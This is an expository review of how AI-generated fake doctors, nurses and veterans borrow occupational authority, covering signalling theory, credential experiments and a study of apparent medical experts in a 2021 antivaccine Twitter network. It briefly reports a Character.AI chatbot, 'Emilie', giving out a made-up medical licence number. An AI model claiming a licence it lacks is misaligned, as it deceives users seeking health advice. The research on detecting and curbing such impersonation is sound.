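# False professional identities made with AI, and the trust people place in doctors, nurses and veterans

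## What occupational authority is and how it can be borrowed

People who sell remedies on social media can now use AI to create a fake doctor who recommends them. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), an analysis of such videos in that country, begins with a TikTok video in which a man presented as a doctor talked about polycystic ovary syndrome, a common condition in women, and repeatedly recommended herbal supplements for it. The writer became suspicious because the man moved unnaturally and odd shadows and swirls crossed the picture.

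Occupational authority is the readiness of others to believe or follow a person because of that person's occupation. Doctors, nurses and veterans have a lot of it. Anyone who can pass for one of them borrows some of that authority without the training or service, and AI has made passing much easier.

Occupational authority can come from expertise, service or both. People believe doctors because doctors have learned things that they have not, and they believe veterans because veterans experienced events firsthand and gave something up to serve. Nurses have some of both kinds of authority. They train and hold licences, but when a nurse describes what happened on a ward during an epidemic, listeners believe the account largely because the nurse was there.

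If an invented doctor recommends cold drinks and painkillers for a sore throat, the advice is still sound, but an invented veteran's account of a battle loses its value, because all of that value came from the speaker's having been there. Another expert can confirm or refute a claim that rests on expertise. Checking a claim that rests on presence mainly means finding out whether the person was there, usually from a record.

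### Why strangers go by the title

A woman with polycystic ovary syndrome cannot tell from a video whether a supplement works. That takes a trial, or at least enough endocrinology to follow an argument about one. She can more easily judge whether the man on the screen is the sort of person who would know, so she relies on that instead. This is reasonable, since most doctors know more than most patients, but it also gives impostors a reason to call themselves doctors.

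Malkoç argues in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) that audiences bring some scepticism to politics and advertising, while people looking for health information are often more receptive to anything with apparent medical authority. Malkoç cites research that finds more of this receptivity among older adults and among people with depression, distress or loneliness. Other work cited in the paper finds that deference to doctors varies a good deal between countries, mostly with how far a culture accepts differences of rank.

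*Factors Affecting Physicians’ Credibility on Twitter When Sharing Health Information* (Ferrell and Campos-Castillo, 2022) divides source credibility into competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, a standard division in persuasion research. Competence is the source's ability or qualifications to know the truth. Trustworthiness is whether the source's motives incline them to be truthful or biased. Goodwill is the extent to which the source has the listener's interests at heart. A source can rate high on one and low on another. For example, a surgeon on commission may be highly competent but have little goodwill.

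In a clinic, a patient has an hour's worth of evidence on all three. On social media, users look in the profile for what Ferrell and Campos-Castillo call authority cues, such as a badge, a link to a hospital or a professional title. Users perceive an account with such cues as an expert, whether or not anyone has checked them. Very few cues may be enough, since in their small experiment a white coat and stethoscope in the profile picture added no measurable credibility to the title "Dr." alone.

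The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethical standards of various occupations. *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* reports the results of its December 2025 poll, in which 75% of respondents rated nurses high or very high. The figure was 67% for military veterans, whom Gallup included for the first time, 57% for medical doctors and 7% for members of Congress. Gallup did not ask about military officers that year. The latest figure for them is 59%, down from 71% in 2017 (Gallup, 2024).

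Doctors' rating also fell, from 77% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, to 53% in December 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low*. The 2025 figure is therefore a small recovery. Even so, someone posing as a doctor is borrowing the authority of one of the best-regarded occupations in the country.

The question is about honesty, so it bears on trustworthiness and perhaps goodwill, but hardly on competence. That is probably why nurses rate 18 points higher than doctors, who train for longer. Respondents also rated occupations in general, and a stranger's account with "RN" in the profile may well get less trust than nurses do as a group. Republicans and those who lean Republican rate veterans 19 points higher than Democrats do, while Democrats rate nurses 17 points higher and doctors 16 points higher than Republicans do. A person choosing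 a false identity for a political message therefore has some reason to fit it to the audience.

### Why a title carries information, and when it stops

The word "doctor" carries meaning even though anyone can claim to be one. *Job Market Signaling*, a 1973 paper by the economist Michael Spence, explains in general how this is possible, using the example of hiring.

An employer cannot tell in advance which applicants are good workers. In a simple example, a good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a weak one is worth 1. Each unit of schooling costs a weak worker 1 and a good worker only half as much, because good workers find it easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − *y*, which is less than 1 if *y* is greater than 1. A good worker who gets it ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is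 more than 1 if *y* is less than 2. So if *y* is between 1 and 2, only good workers get the schooling, and the employer is right to treat a diploma as the mark of a good worker.

Schooling teaches nothing in this example. The diploma carries information only because it is harder for one group to earn than for the other. Economists call this costly signalling. The difference in difficulty is essential, because a signal that is equally hard for everyone to earn would not distinguish the groups.

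The same reasoning applies to a medical title as to a diploma. A qualified doctor can display the title with almost no further expense or effort. An impostor has to spend money or effort to look the part and also faces an expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. The title separates doctors from impostors as long as this combined burden exceeds what the impostor stands to gain.

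Suppose a fake doctor would bring a supplement seller an extra $10,000 in sales, an actor and a studio cost $3,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 penalty. The expected cost is $13,000, so the fraud loses money on average. If the seller instead generates the doctor with AI for $50 and posts from an anonymous account, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same penalty, the expected cost falls to $150 and the fraud becomes profitable.

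Malkoç describes medical authority as resting on education, licensure and accountability. For most of the past century, a false doctor who saw patients in person had to show their face and give a name and address that the authorities could trace. Lawyers call it "holding out" when someone presents themselves to the public as licensed or qualified to practise, and the offence does not depend on anyone getting hurt. Athni explains in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that Pennsylvania's medical practice law covers false professional titles and claims of licensure, and that a court can order the conduct to stop even when no patient has been harmed.

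AI did not start the decline, since people have always been able to type "Dr." into a profile. Performing as a doctor was still harder, because somebody had to talk like one on camera for several minutes, and viewers could recognise that person afterwards. Generative AI brings the cost of each additional performance close to zero, which is the change Malkoç stresses. It also lowers the chance of punishment, because the police cannot identify anyone from an invented face.

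Viewers cannot easily make up for this by paying closer attention. In the studies that Malkoç cites, listeners correctly identified AI voice clones only about 60% of the time, and in about 80% of trials they thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person.

In Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, warned that patients harmed by following advice from a deepfake of a doctor could sue the real physician. In Spence's terms, the honest holder of the signal would then bear the penalty for the impostor's use of it.

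Each fake doctor also harms real ones by making the title slightly less reliable. If a feed contains as many false doctors as true ones, "Dr." is accurate half the time. It is harder to establish whether the public has begun to trust the title less. Malkoç cites survey data in which people who often encounter health misinformation on social media have 1.66 times the odds of distrusting the health care system. But people who already distrust it may see more of that material, so the figure does not show which comes first.

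### Five ways of borrowing, and the check for each

Two checks come up repeatedly, and each detects some kinds of borrowing but misses others. Identity verification confirms that an account belongs to the person or body it names. Credential verification confirms that the account holder has the licence, post or service record claimed, usually through a licence register, the official list of people allowed to practise a profession.

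| Way of borrowing authority | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A real professional speaks outside their field | A licensed dentist tells followers which vaccines to skip | Comparing the speaker's specialty with the subject; identity and credential verification both pass |
| A person lies about a credential | A man who never served tells war stories as a veteran | Credential verification, against a licence register or service records |
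| Cloned professional | Faked videos of Sanjay Gupta, CNN's medical correspondent, promote an Alzheimer's "cure" | Identity verification, or asking the real person |
| Invented professional | Doctors who do not exist appear in the Kilo network's advertising | Credential verification, since no licence exists; identity verification also fails |
| A chatbot plays a professional | "Emilie", a character on the platform Character.AI, gives out a made-up Pennsylvania licence number | A rule that no software may claim a licence; a register search also exposes the number |

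A cloned professional is a real one whose face, voice or name somebody uses without consent. Looking the person up backfires in this case, because a careful viewer who searches for Sanjay Gupta finds a real neurosurgeon and comes away more convinced. Gupta has said that the fakes deceived some of his acquaintances, according to Axios, and even other doctors, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, calls for professional identity verification in addition to content moderation.

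A clone differs from a legitimate digital double because the person copied has not consented. The American Medical Association wants to ban AI-made content that falsely conveys a physician's endorsement or judgment without informed consent and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient. Under its principles, employing a doctor does not give a hospital the right to the doctor's likeness, so a platform that wants to check consent has to ask the doctor.

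An invented professional can be hard to catch if the maker picks a common name. A search for an invented name should find nothing, but a register with several doctors called James Miller will seem to confirm a James Miller who never existed, unless the checker also asks for a licence number and compares the face.

Software can detect that a video was made with AI, but not whether the person presented as a doctor is one. The flaws in the video that allAfrica described showed that AI had made it, but not whether it used a real doctor's face. Detectors miss every impostor who appears in person, and they flag real doctors who have agreed to an AI double. They are also unreliable. Malkoç cites drops of up to 50% in a standard accuracy score under real-world conditions.

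The dentist in the table has committed no fraud, and verification may worsen the problem, because a genuine badge can lend credibility to posts on subjects unrelated to the credential (the virtual lab coat effect).

A company can also give a chatbot a professional title without claiming that it has a licence. Athni calls this title appropriation and distinguishes it from explicit impersonation, as with Emilie. One example is Doctronic, a system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Its makers market it as an AI doctor but state in the small print that it has no licence and does not practise medicine. Searching a register for its licence would not expose a false claim, because the makers don't claim that it has one. Only a rule about the words themselves would cover this, such as the California law that bars AI systems from using letters like "MD" or "RN".

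*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), a later article, classifies only medical deception that uses AI to borrow a physician's identity. The five-way division above is based on whose authority is borrowed, so it also covers false claims to be a nurse or veteran, and deception without AI. The narrower scope may be more useful to a platform deciding which videos to remove, but it leaves out people who lie without AI, whom a licensing body can catch most easily by checking a register.

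Neither scheme covers the kind of borrowing that Malkoç calls clinical language shielding, which uses fluent medical vocabulary and fabricated citations to support a false claim. The text may name no doctor, in which case there is no licence to look up. Malkoç recommends verifying the source's identity, which would at least let readers see that no identifiable clinician stands behind the text.

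## Experiments on titles: what a claimed credential does to belief

Gallup's ratings show how much people trust doctors in general. To test what the title adds to an unfamiliar account, researchers invent a profile and randomly assign people to see it with or without the credential, so any difference in their answers beyond random noise comes from the credential.

Jalbert, Harris and Williams (2025), in *Who is perceived to be an expert on COVID-19 vaccines*, report four experiments in which participants viewed Twitter profiles with or without biomedical credentials and rated each user's expertise on COVID-19 vaccination. Credentials consistently raised the ratings by a large amount, including among participants who were unvaccinated, hesitant about vaccines or conservative. Liberal and vaccinated participants sometimes responded more strongly, but these differences were much smaller than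 the effect of the credentials.

In these results, even an audience that rejects mainstream medical advice takes "MD" in a profile as a sign of expertise. This counts against the common account that conservatives and vaccine sceptics stopped recognising medical credentials during the pandemic, and it explains why a person campaigning against vaccines would want the letters. But participants were asked only whether the user was an expert, so someone could say yes and still disbelieve everything the user posted.

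### Four outcomes

Suppose a woman watches a video in which a man posing as a doctor recommends a herbal supplement. She may take him for an expert (which experimenters call perceived expertise), come to think that the supplement works (belief in the message), intend to send the video to her sister (intention to share), and buy and take the supplement (action, or behaviour).

One of these often occurs without the next. She might think the man is a real doctor who is taking money from the manufacturer, or she might send the video to her sister to ask whether it is nonsense. Most experiments measure only one or two of the four, nearly always with a questionnaire. A title can have a big effect on the first and hardly any on the last.

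### Perceived expertise, and what competes with the title

Jalbert and colleagues used profiles that gave people little to judge besides credentials. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) examined how people judge an expert who also has opinions.

The researchers first asked 208 Americans which attributes matter in deciding who is an expert. Personal experience, intelligence and moral character came near the top, and respondents did not think an expert's politics mattered much. Next, 498 people read short biographies of fictional experts on six topics, such as nutrition and police brutality. The researchers varied seven features of the biographies independently to estimate the effect of each. Long experience in the subject raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread),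 and a relevant degree raised it by 0.53. A degree from a famous university added only 0.11 and a large social media following 0.09.

Participants who read that an expert had a relevant degree also assumed that the expert had studied the topic for longer, attended a more prestigious institution and was better known, regardless of what they read about those things in the biography. Someone inventing a doctor therefore needs to make up few other career details.

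In the third study, 1,776 people who were either pro-choice or pro-life read about a researcher with a best-selling book on abortion. One version of the researcher had a medical degree and a long publication record, while the other had a degree in mechanical engineering and had taken up the subject three years before the book. The description presented the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, or didn't mention the researcher's view. That view accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in trust, and qualifications for about 7.5%. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust averaged 5.05 for the less qualified researcher who agreed with them and 4.01 for the highly qualified one who did not.

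The medical background still increased trust, by about the same amount whether or not the researcher agreed with the reader. An impostor can exploit both effects by inventing a doctor who holds the audience's opinions, which a real doctor may not share.

Güngör and colleagues picked abortion because most people already had a view on it, and they expect expertise to have more effect on less contested subjects. That seems right for a subject like sore throats. But Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people thought those who shared their politics were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them even when others were more accurate. So a supplement seller might gain something by giving a fake doctor the same politics as the intended buyers.

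Appearance seems to add little to a title. In Ferrell and Campos-Castillo's experiment with 205 participants, a "Dr." pictured in a white coat was no more credible on average than one pictured in a blue sweater or shown without a picture. Every version carried the title, so the experiment did not test the effect of the title itself. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.40, about the difference earlier studies had found between physicians and peers, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

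The one difference between groups was that, when the physician wore the white coat, people with a regular doctor or nurse rated his goodwill higher than people without one did. Ferrell and Campos-Castillo conclude that formal dress can raise a physician's credibility among people who have a regular provider. The coat may instead have put off some people without one, which fits their estimates at least as well. Compared with no picture, the coat lowered goodwill by about 0.6 on a standardised scale among people without a regular provider, and made almost no difference among those with one.

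### Belief in the message

The 2020 review *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* reports that participants found the expert more credible in every study it covered that compared an expert with a stranger or a peer. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage than this older research suggested. Their paper, *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, combined 16 estimates from 10 papers of experiments on health claims. Experts were more persuasive than ordinary users by 0.20 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the expert's version was more convinced than about 58% of those who saw the ordinary user's. With no difference, that figure would be 50%.

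The 95% confidence interval, 0.009 to 0.387, barely excludes zero. The results also varied widely between studies, more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Simmonds and colleagues estimate, an expert would be less persuasive than an ordinary user in nearly three settings out of ten. Their measure of persuasion also includes ratings of the source's credibility, so 0.20 only approximates the effect on belief in the message itself.

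A title's effect may depend partly on whether it fits everything else the reader sees. In an experiment by Lee and Sundar, 63 people read tweets about weight loss. Doctors were more persuasive than ordinary users when the account had many followers, and less persuasive when it had few. In another experiment, by Walther and colleagues, an expert lost the advantage by giving advice that people could not follow, such as using an HIV testing app that was not available. Two other papers looked for similar effects and did not find them.

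A title can also fail to make a speaker more credible when nothing is obviously wrong. Heiss and colleagues, also in the review, showed 956 Americans TikTok videos correcting misperceptions about depression and suicide. Viewers rated a speaker who identified as a clinical psychologist as less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom. Sharon and colleagues tested answers about vaccines on a question-and-answer site. Health professionals seemed more trustworthy than parents and other ordinary users, but their advantage was larger when the answer favoured vaccination. A false doctor who argues against vaccines therefore probably gains less from the title than a real doctor who recommends them, as people expect doctors to do.

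Simmonds and colleagues consider several explanations for the small average effect. People may be suspicious of titles online, may not pay much attention to them, or may value what patients and carers know from experience. If the last is the main reason, a false patient could persuade people about as well as a false doctor, and checking a register would not expose the false patient.

Kuutila, Kiili and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing complexities when adult readers engage in the credibility evaluation*, tested false claims as well as true ones, which makes their study more relevant to misinformation. They generated short health posts that varied in the source's expertise, gender and ethnicity, the accuracy of the claim, and the evidence given for it, such as research or personal experience. The 844 participants gave 8,380 credibility ratings. For both accurate and inaccurate posts, the ratings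 depended most on whether the claim matched what the reader already believed and whether the source was an expert. The quality of the evidence mattered relatively little.

This is compatible with the small average in the meta-analysis, because source expertise can be one of the strongest influences on a rating without being strong in absolute terms. It also means that a false claim gains from an expert source much as a true one does, and that an impostor needs little evidence. However, participants in the Kuutila experiment came from two crowdsourcing platforms, and those on one were much more likely to give false posts high ratings, so the results depend partly on who the readers are.

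### Sharing

The evidence on sharing is mixed. Simmonds and colleagues found 17 comparisons between experts and ordinary users. Experts' posts got more shares in seven, ordinary users' posts got more in four, and six showed no difference. Most of these comparisons count shares of real posts, where experts and ordinary users also differ in what they write, how many followers they have and whom the platform shows their posts to. Only three of the experiments asked about sharing, and an expert source did not raise the overall intention to share in any of them.

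Belief may not be the main reason people share things. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants agreed much more with a scientifically accurate dialogue than with two pseudoscientific ones (average ratings of 5.64 against 4.09 and 4.03). Their willingness to share the dialogues did not differ significantly. The experiment varied the content and not the speaker, but if such a large change in content has little effect on sharing, changing the speaker's title may have even less.

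Ferrell and Campos-Castillo offer a clue about why. Participants who rated the physician's goodwill higher said they were more likely to like, retweet or share the post or follow the physician, but ratings of competence and trustworthiness made almost no difference. A medical title mostly signals competence, so a false doctor who wants people to share a video might do better to seem kind than highly qualified. That remains a guess, because the experiment did not randomly vary kindness.

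### Action

The best experiment on how a claimed credential affects action used false doctors, with an ethics board's approval. For *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) hired actors to record a 40-second message recommending the flu vaccine. Each actor recorded it once in a shirt and tie with a white coat and stethoscope, and once in a plain white short-sleeved shirt. The script was the same except that "cannot" became "can't". The participants were men without a college education who had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. The comparison between coat and plain shirt covered 845 Black men, all of whom watched Black actors. The men were told that the speakers were actors only at the end of the follow-up survey.

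The coat made the man seem more expert, as an impostor would want. Viewers rated him 0.54 standard deviations lower in a plain shirt on a combined measure of his qualifications, their trust in his advice and their interest in hearing more of it. Yet they rated the message about equally in both cases. Men who saw the plain shirt were as willing to get a flu vaccine as those who saw the coat, and their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine was 8.8 percentage points higher.

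The plain shirt worked best on the most reluctant men, those who had never had a flu vaccine. Compared with the white coat, it raised their intention to get a flu vaccine by 47% and a COVID-19 vaccine by 49%. Alsan and Eichmeyer suggest that doctors are socially distant from poorer patients, which may make them less credible where trust is low. The script also included the sentence "I get the flu shot every year to protect myself," which may sound more persuasive from someone like the viewer than from a doctor, whose job is to recommend vaccines.

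At least two weeks later, the men who had seen the plain shirt were 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had been to get the vaccine. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring what people did, but the evidence is thin. The figure is based on 151 people, fewer than one in five of those who watched the videos, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Non-Experts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (Alsan and Eichmeyer, 2021). A gap that large would arise by chance about 7.5% of the time if the coat made no difference. The answers were also self-reports. Pharmacies recorded almost no use of the researchers' free vaccine coupons, probably because they billed insurers instead.

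The experiment's firmer finding is that a costume can make a speaker seem much better qualified without making anyone more willing to do what he recommends. The evidence is too weak to conclude that white coats put people off vaccines. Every group watched a video, so the experiment also cannot show whether the doctor persuaded anyone at all.

Genuine experts can also fail to persuade people. In a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom during the 2021 COVID-19 vaccination campaign, Panizza and colleagues (2023) showed participants messages correcting vaccine misconceptions. A group of medical experts had endorsed the corrections, but the messages changed neither attitudes nor behaviour. A similar study in Italy had succeeded.

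Surveys give a more favourable picture of professionals. Kirkpatrick and Lawrie (2024), in *TikTok as a Source of Health Information and Misinformation for Young Women*, surveyed 1,172 American women aged 18 to 29. Of the 955 who had received health information from a health professional on TikTok, 43% had acted on it, compared with 38% of the 963 who had received it from a general user.

The difference of five or six points does not show that the title made women act, because nobody randomly assigned them to hear the same advice from a professional or a general user. Professionals may give advice that is easier or safer to follow, such as wearing sunscreen. The women also said they got health information from professionals more often, so they had more chances to act on it at least once. A woman who followed advice may also later remember the source as better qualified than it was.

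Checking a poster's qualifications was the least frequent of the six kinds of verification that Kirkpatrick and Lawrie asked about, and only 19% of the women who had seen health information on TikTok said they always did it. Some of the "professionals" in the survey were therefore presumably only perceived experts. The women also said they were less likely to fact-check information from a professional than from a general user, which would help an impostor.

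Even if the title caused the whole difference, it would have less effect on what the women intended to do than on what they believed. They rated information from professionals as much more credible, 5.16 against 3.95 on a seven-point scale, a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The gap was only about 0.3 when they rated how likely they were to act on such information.

| Study and what differed | Perceived expertise | Belief in the message | Sharing | Action |
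|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalbert and colleagues: credentials in a profile | Large increase | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Güngör and colleagues: qualifications and politics | Both raise trust, politics more | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kuutila and colleagues: source, claim and evidence | Not measured | Experts' posts more credible, true or false | Not measured | Not measured |
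| Ferrell and Campos-Castillo: profile picture of a "Dr." | No average difference | Not measured | Intention only; higher with goodwill | Not measured |
| Alsan and Eichmeyer: white coat or plain shirt | Coat much higher | No clear difference | Not measured separately | Plain shirt ahead, on weak evidence |
| Kirkpatrick and Lawrie: no random assignment | Not measured | Professionals' information more credible | Not measured | 43% against 38%, self-reported |

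### Doctors made with AI

Leaving chatbots aside, no experiment seems to have isolated the effect of an AI-made doctor's title on belief yet. Such an experiment would show everyone the same generated face reading the same script, with the caption "Dr." for half of them. The existing experiments vary other things.

Malkoç cites work by Liu and colleagues that compared AI doctor avatars with one another and found that older-looking ones received higher trust ratings. Malkoç also hypothesizes that people will believe and follow a false claim more readily when it is worded in clinical rather than everyday language, but leaves this for others to test.

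*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes two experiments on the apparent source of health information. In the first, by Xie and Li, 120 participants found AI-generated health news harder to detect when it came from an authoritative source. In the second, by Xu and colleagues, 543 participants read corrections of misinformation, which worked better when attributed to a government health authority than to a chatbot or no named source. Both experiments concern written information, and an agency's name differs from a doctor's title. Deepfake doctors may plausibly exploit the same trust in authority, but neither experiment tested this.

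*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) comes closest in method. The researchers kept the script constant and changed only the generated presenter's appearance, to match the culture of viewers with low literacy. They measured belief before the video, straight afterwards, and two and three weeks later, and compared the results with those of people who saw no video. The same design would work for a title such as "doctor", and the delayed measurements would show whether its influence lasts. The paper also cites a finding that AI-generated video still influenced people's beliefs after a warning that it was synthetic, so labelling a fake doctor as AI may not cancel the effect.

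## Apparent medical experts in the antivaccine network on Twitter, 2021

Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, studied real posts on the platform now called X. They counted the apparent medical experts among accounts that argued against COVID-19 vaccines, and tested whether the credentials in their profiles brought them more attention. In experiments on titles, by contrast, participants read posts written by researchers, and nobody is trying to persuade them.

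All the posts date from April 2021. Harris, then a doctoral student in biology at Stanford, told Hansen (2024) that the United States was opening vaccination to all adults that month. Twitter suited the question because many people went there to hear from experts, and its feed showed little about who was posting.

### From 4.2 million posts to a network

The researchers collected 4,276,842 posts containing words such as "vaxx", "jab", "dose" or "Pfizer". About 5.4 million users had written or retweeted something about vaccines, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers kept only accounts with a repeat audience. They linked two accounts if at least two users had retweeted each of the two at least ten times. For example, if Ann and Ben both retweeted a cardiologist at least ten times and a radio host at least ten times, the cardiologist and the host would be linked, even if they had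 never heard of each other.

This produced a network of 7,720 accounts with 72,034 links. One viral post was not enough for an account to be included, so the network covers people who already had loyal followers and provides little evidence about a newcomer who adds "MD" to an empty profile.

One researcher then read every profile, and a second checked a sample of 500. They excluded organisations, bots and accounts that were not in English. Of the remaining 5,147 individuals, 678 (13%) were perceived experts, meaning that their name or description included a title such as "Dr", letters such as "MD", "RN" or "PhD", or a relevant job such as "retired nurse". Enthusiasm for a field, such as "virology is the coolest", did not count. The researchers wanted to capture what a hurried reader would see, so they included practitioners of alternative medicine and apparent parodies such as "Dr Evil".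 They also included people called "Dr" whose description mentioned a doctorate in literature, because the feed showed names without descriptions.

The researchers looked for communities with a program called Infomap, which in effect follows a random walk along the links between accounts. Accounts form a community if the walk tends to stay among them for a long time. The program found two large communities, with 3,443 and 2,704 accounts.

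The program had no information about opinions, so three people read 392 popular tweets by central members of both communities. They often disagreed about individual tweets but mostly agreed on where each user stood. Of the tweets that took a side, almost all in the larger community favoured the vaccines and almost all in the smaller one were hostile to them, so the researchers called the communities provaccine and antivaccine. The labels are a little rough, because some members of the antivaccine community praised the vaccines, usually to argue that such good protection made mandates unnecessary.

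Perceived experts made up 17.2% of the individuals in the provaccine community (386 accounts) and 9.8% in the antivaccine community (185 accounts). About a third of the perceived experts in the two communities were therefore on the antivaccine side, although surveys of medical staff had found broad support for vaccination. Harris and colleagues worry that Twitter users would have underestimated how much doctors agreed about vaccination.

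### What the apparent experts shared

The researchers also checked 79,942 links. They counted a link as low-quality if Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources, scored the linked site low or very low. In the antivaccine community, 30% of perceived experts and 31% of other individuals shared at least one such link. In the provaccine community, fewer than 1% of individuals did.

Credentials made no visible difference to whether an antivaccine account shared unreliable sources. But perceived experts in both communities shared academic papers at a significantly higher rate than other users, and about one in ten of those in the antivaccine community shared both papers and low-quality sites. A follower of one of these accounts would have seen someone with a medical title citing journals, as a real expert does.

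These measures are crude because the ratings apply to whole sites rather than articles, and people sometimes post a link to criticise it. The researchers also did not check whether the antivaccine accounts described the papers accurately.

### Their place in the network

Harris and colleagues used several measures of how central each account was. The simplest, degree, counts an account's links to other accounts that share its audience. PageRank also gives more weight to links with well-connected accounts. On both measures, perceived experts held 20% of the top 50 places in the antivaccine community, about twice their share of its members.

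Some accounts acted as bridges, meaning that their audience included people from both communities. Five of the ten strongest bridges were perceived experts. Four of them argued for the vaccines in technical detail, and the fifth made dramatic claims about the risks. In this small group, at least, these accounts mostly supplied accurate information.

### How large the boost was

Perceived experts may attract attention for reasons unrelated to their titles. For instance, they posted more often than other users, which by itself would earn them more retweets. The researchers used propensity score matching to try to remove such differences.

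The researchers first estimated each account's propensity score, which is the probability that an account with its features would be a perceived expert. These features included the number of followers, the number of posts about vaccines, the age of the account, whether Twitter had verified it, how often it posted links, and which part of the network it belonged to. The researchers then matched each perceived expert with the three accounts without credentials whose scores were closest, and compared the attention they received. If the matching works, the two groups are alike on all the listed features and differ in their credentials.

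In the antivaccine community, a perceived expert's median post received an estimated 1.43 times as many retweets as it would have without the credentials, based on a comparison with matched accounts. The 95% confidence interval is 1.02 to 1.99, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no boost to a doubling.

Median likes did not differ significantly between perceived experts and other accounts. Perceived experts did have a higher h-index for both likes and retweets. An account has an h-index of 12 if 12 of its posts have at least 12 likes (or retweets) each. Perceived experts' central position largely disappeared when the researchers matched them with similar accounts without credentials, and in the antivaccine community they were no more central on average than those accounts.

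Matching can only balance features that the researchers measured. They did not match on what the posts said, and perceived experts cited more research. Readers may have retweeted perceived experts because they explained a paper well or had appeared on television, and might have retweeted them even without the "Dr". In that case, an impostor who used only the title would get a smaller boost than 1.43.

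The estimate could also be lower than the long-run value of a credential. If a medical title helped an account gain followers in the years before April 2021, matching on follower count removes that part of the title's effect.

Harris and colleagues had expected apparent medical expertise to give accounts a bigger boost in the antivaccine community, because a doctor who opposes vaccination is a surprising source, and people find messages from surprising sources more persuasive. They found no significant difference between the communities. When they changed the rule for linking accounts, the boost to median retweets was larger on the antivaccine side, so the question remains open. Either way, people who distrusted official medical advice passed on more from accounts that looked medical, which fits Jalbert and colleagues' finding that vaccine-hesitant people also read credentials as a sign of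 expertise.

Retweets also do not measure harm directly. The researchers could not see how many people read a post, or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of it.

### Later months and other platforms

The results come from one month of mostly English-language discussion on Twitter, which has since changed its owner, name and verification system. Harris and colleagues say that others need to test the results elsewhere.

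*Communication of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media by Physicians in the US* (Sule, DaCosta and colleagues, 2023) covered a longer period, from January 2021 to May 2022, and several platforms. The researchers found 52 US physicians who had posted claims that contradicted official guidance or the scientific evidence. Of these, 37 did so on Twitter, where their median following was 67,400. Facebook was used by 23, Instagram by 19 and YouTube by five, with many active on several platforms, and some of the posts came from TikTok. The behaviour was therefore not limited to Twitter, but the study had no comparison group of people without a medical title, so it does not show whether a title brought extra attention on the other platforms.

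### Real doctors among them

Nobody checked the credentials in the Twitter study. Harris told Hansen that the aim was to see the accounts as an online audience would. The 185 antivaccine perceived experts could include practising doctors, retired nurses, people with unrelated doctorates and impostors, in unknown proportions.

Some of the apparent experts were probably genuine, because several of the best-known campaigners against vaccines were. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2021), a campaign group, named twelve people as the source of up to 65% of antivaccine content on Facebook and Twitter. According to Harris and colleagues, six of this "Disinformation Dozen" gave medical credentials in their profiles. The Center describes Sherri Tenpenny and Rashid Buttar as osteopathic physicians, Christiane Northrup as an obstetrician and gynaecologist, and Ben Tapper as a chiropractor.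 PolitiFact also describes Joseph Mercola, who sold supplements, as a physician.

The 65% figure combines about 689,000 shares of posts on Facebook, 73% of which the Center traced to the twelve, with about 123,000 tweets, 17% of which it traced to them. In *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, Bickert (2021), Facebook's vice president for content policy, objected that the Facebook figure rested on 483 pieces of content from 30 groups, and that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine content. The 0.05% covers all posts about vaccines, true or false, so it is not comparable with the 73%. But the Center's sample seems too narrow to support a claim about the whole of Facebook. This does not affect the number of people on the list with medical credentials.

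Sule and colleagues identified doctors who were spreading false claims about COVID-19. Of the 50 who had ever held a US licence, 44 (88%) still had an active one in at least one state. A platform that checked licences would therefore have certified dozens of these doctors, and perhaps given them badges. The 88% cannot be applied to the accounts in the Twitter network, because Sule and colleagues looked for real physicians and would have left out impostors.

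### What medical boards have done

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can reprimand them or suspend or revoke their licences. In July 2021 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, warned that doctors who spread misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines risked discipline.

Medical boards rarely disciplined doctors for spreading misinformation. Saver (2024), in *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation*, reviewed 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states, nearly all the published cases from January 2020 to May 2023. Six involved misinformation to the public, 21 involved misinformation to a doctor's own patients, and 1,911 involved negligence. Penalties for misinformation were mostly light, and no board revoked a licence for it. Simone Gold, founder of the antivaccine group America's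 Frontline Doctors, had her California licence made inactive, but only because she had pleaded guilty to an offence in the attack on the US Capitol.

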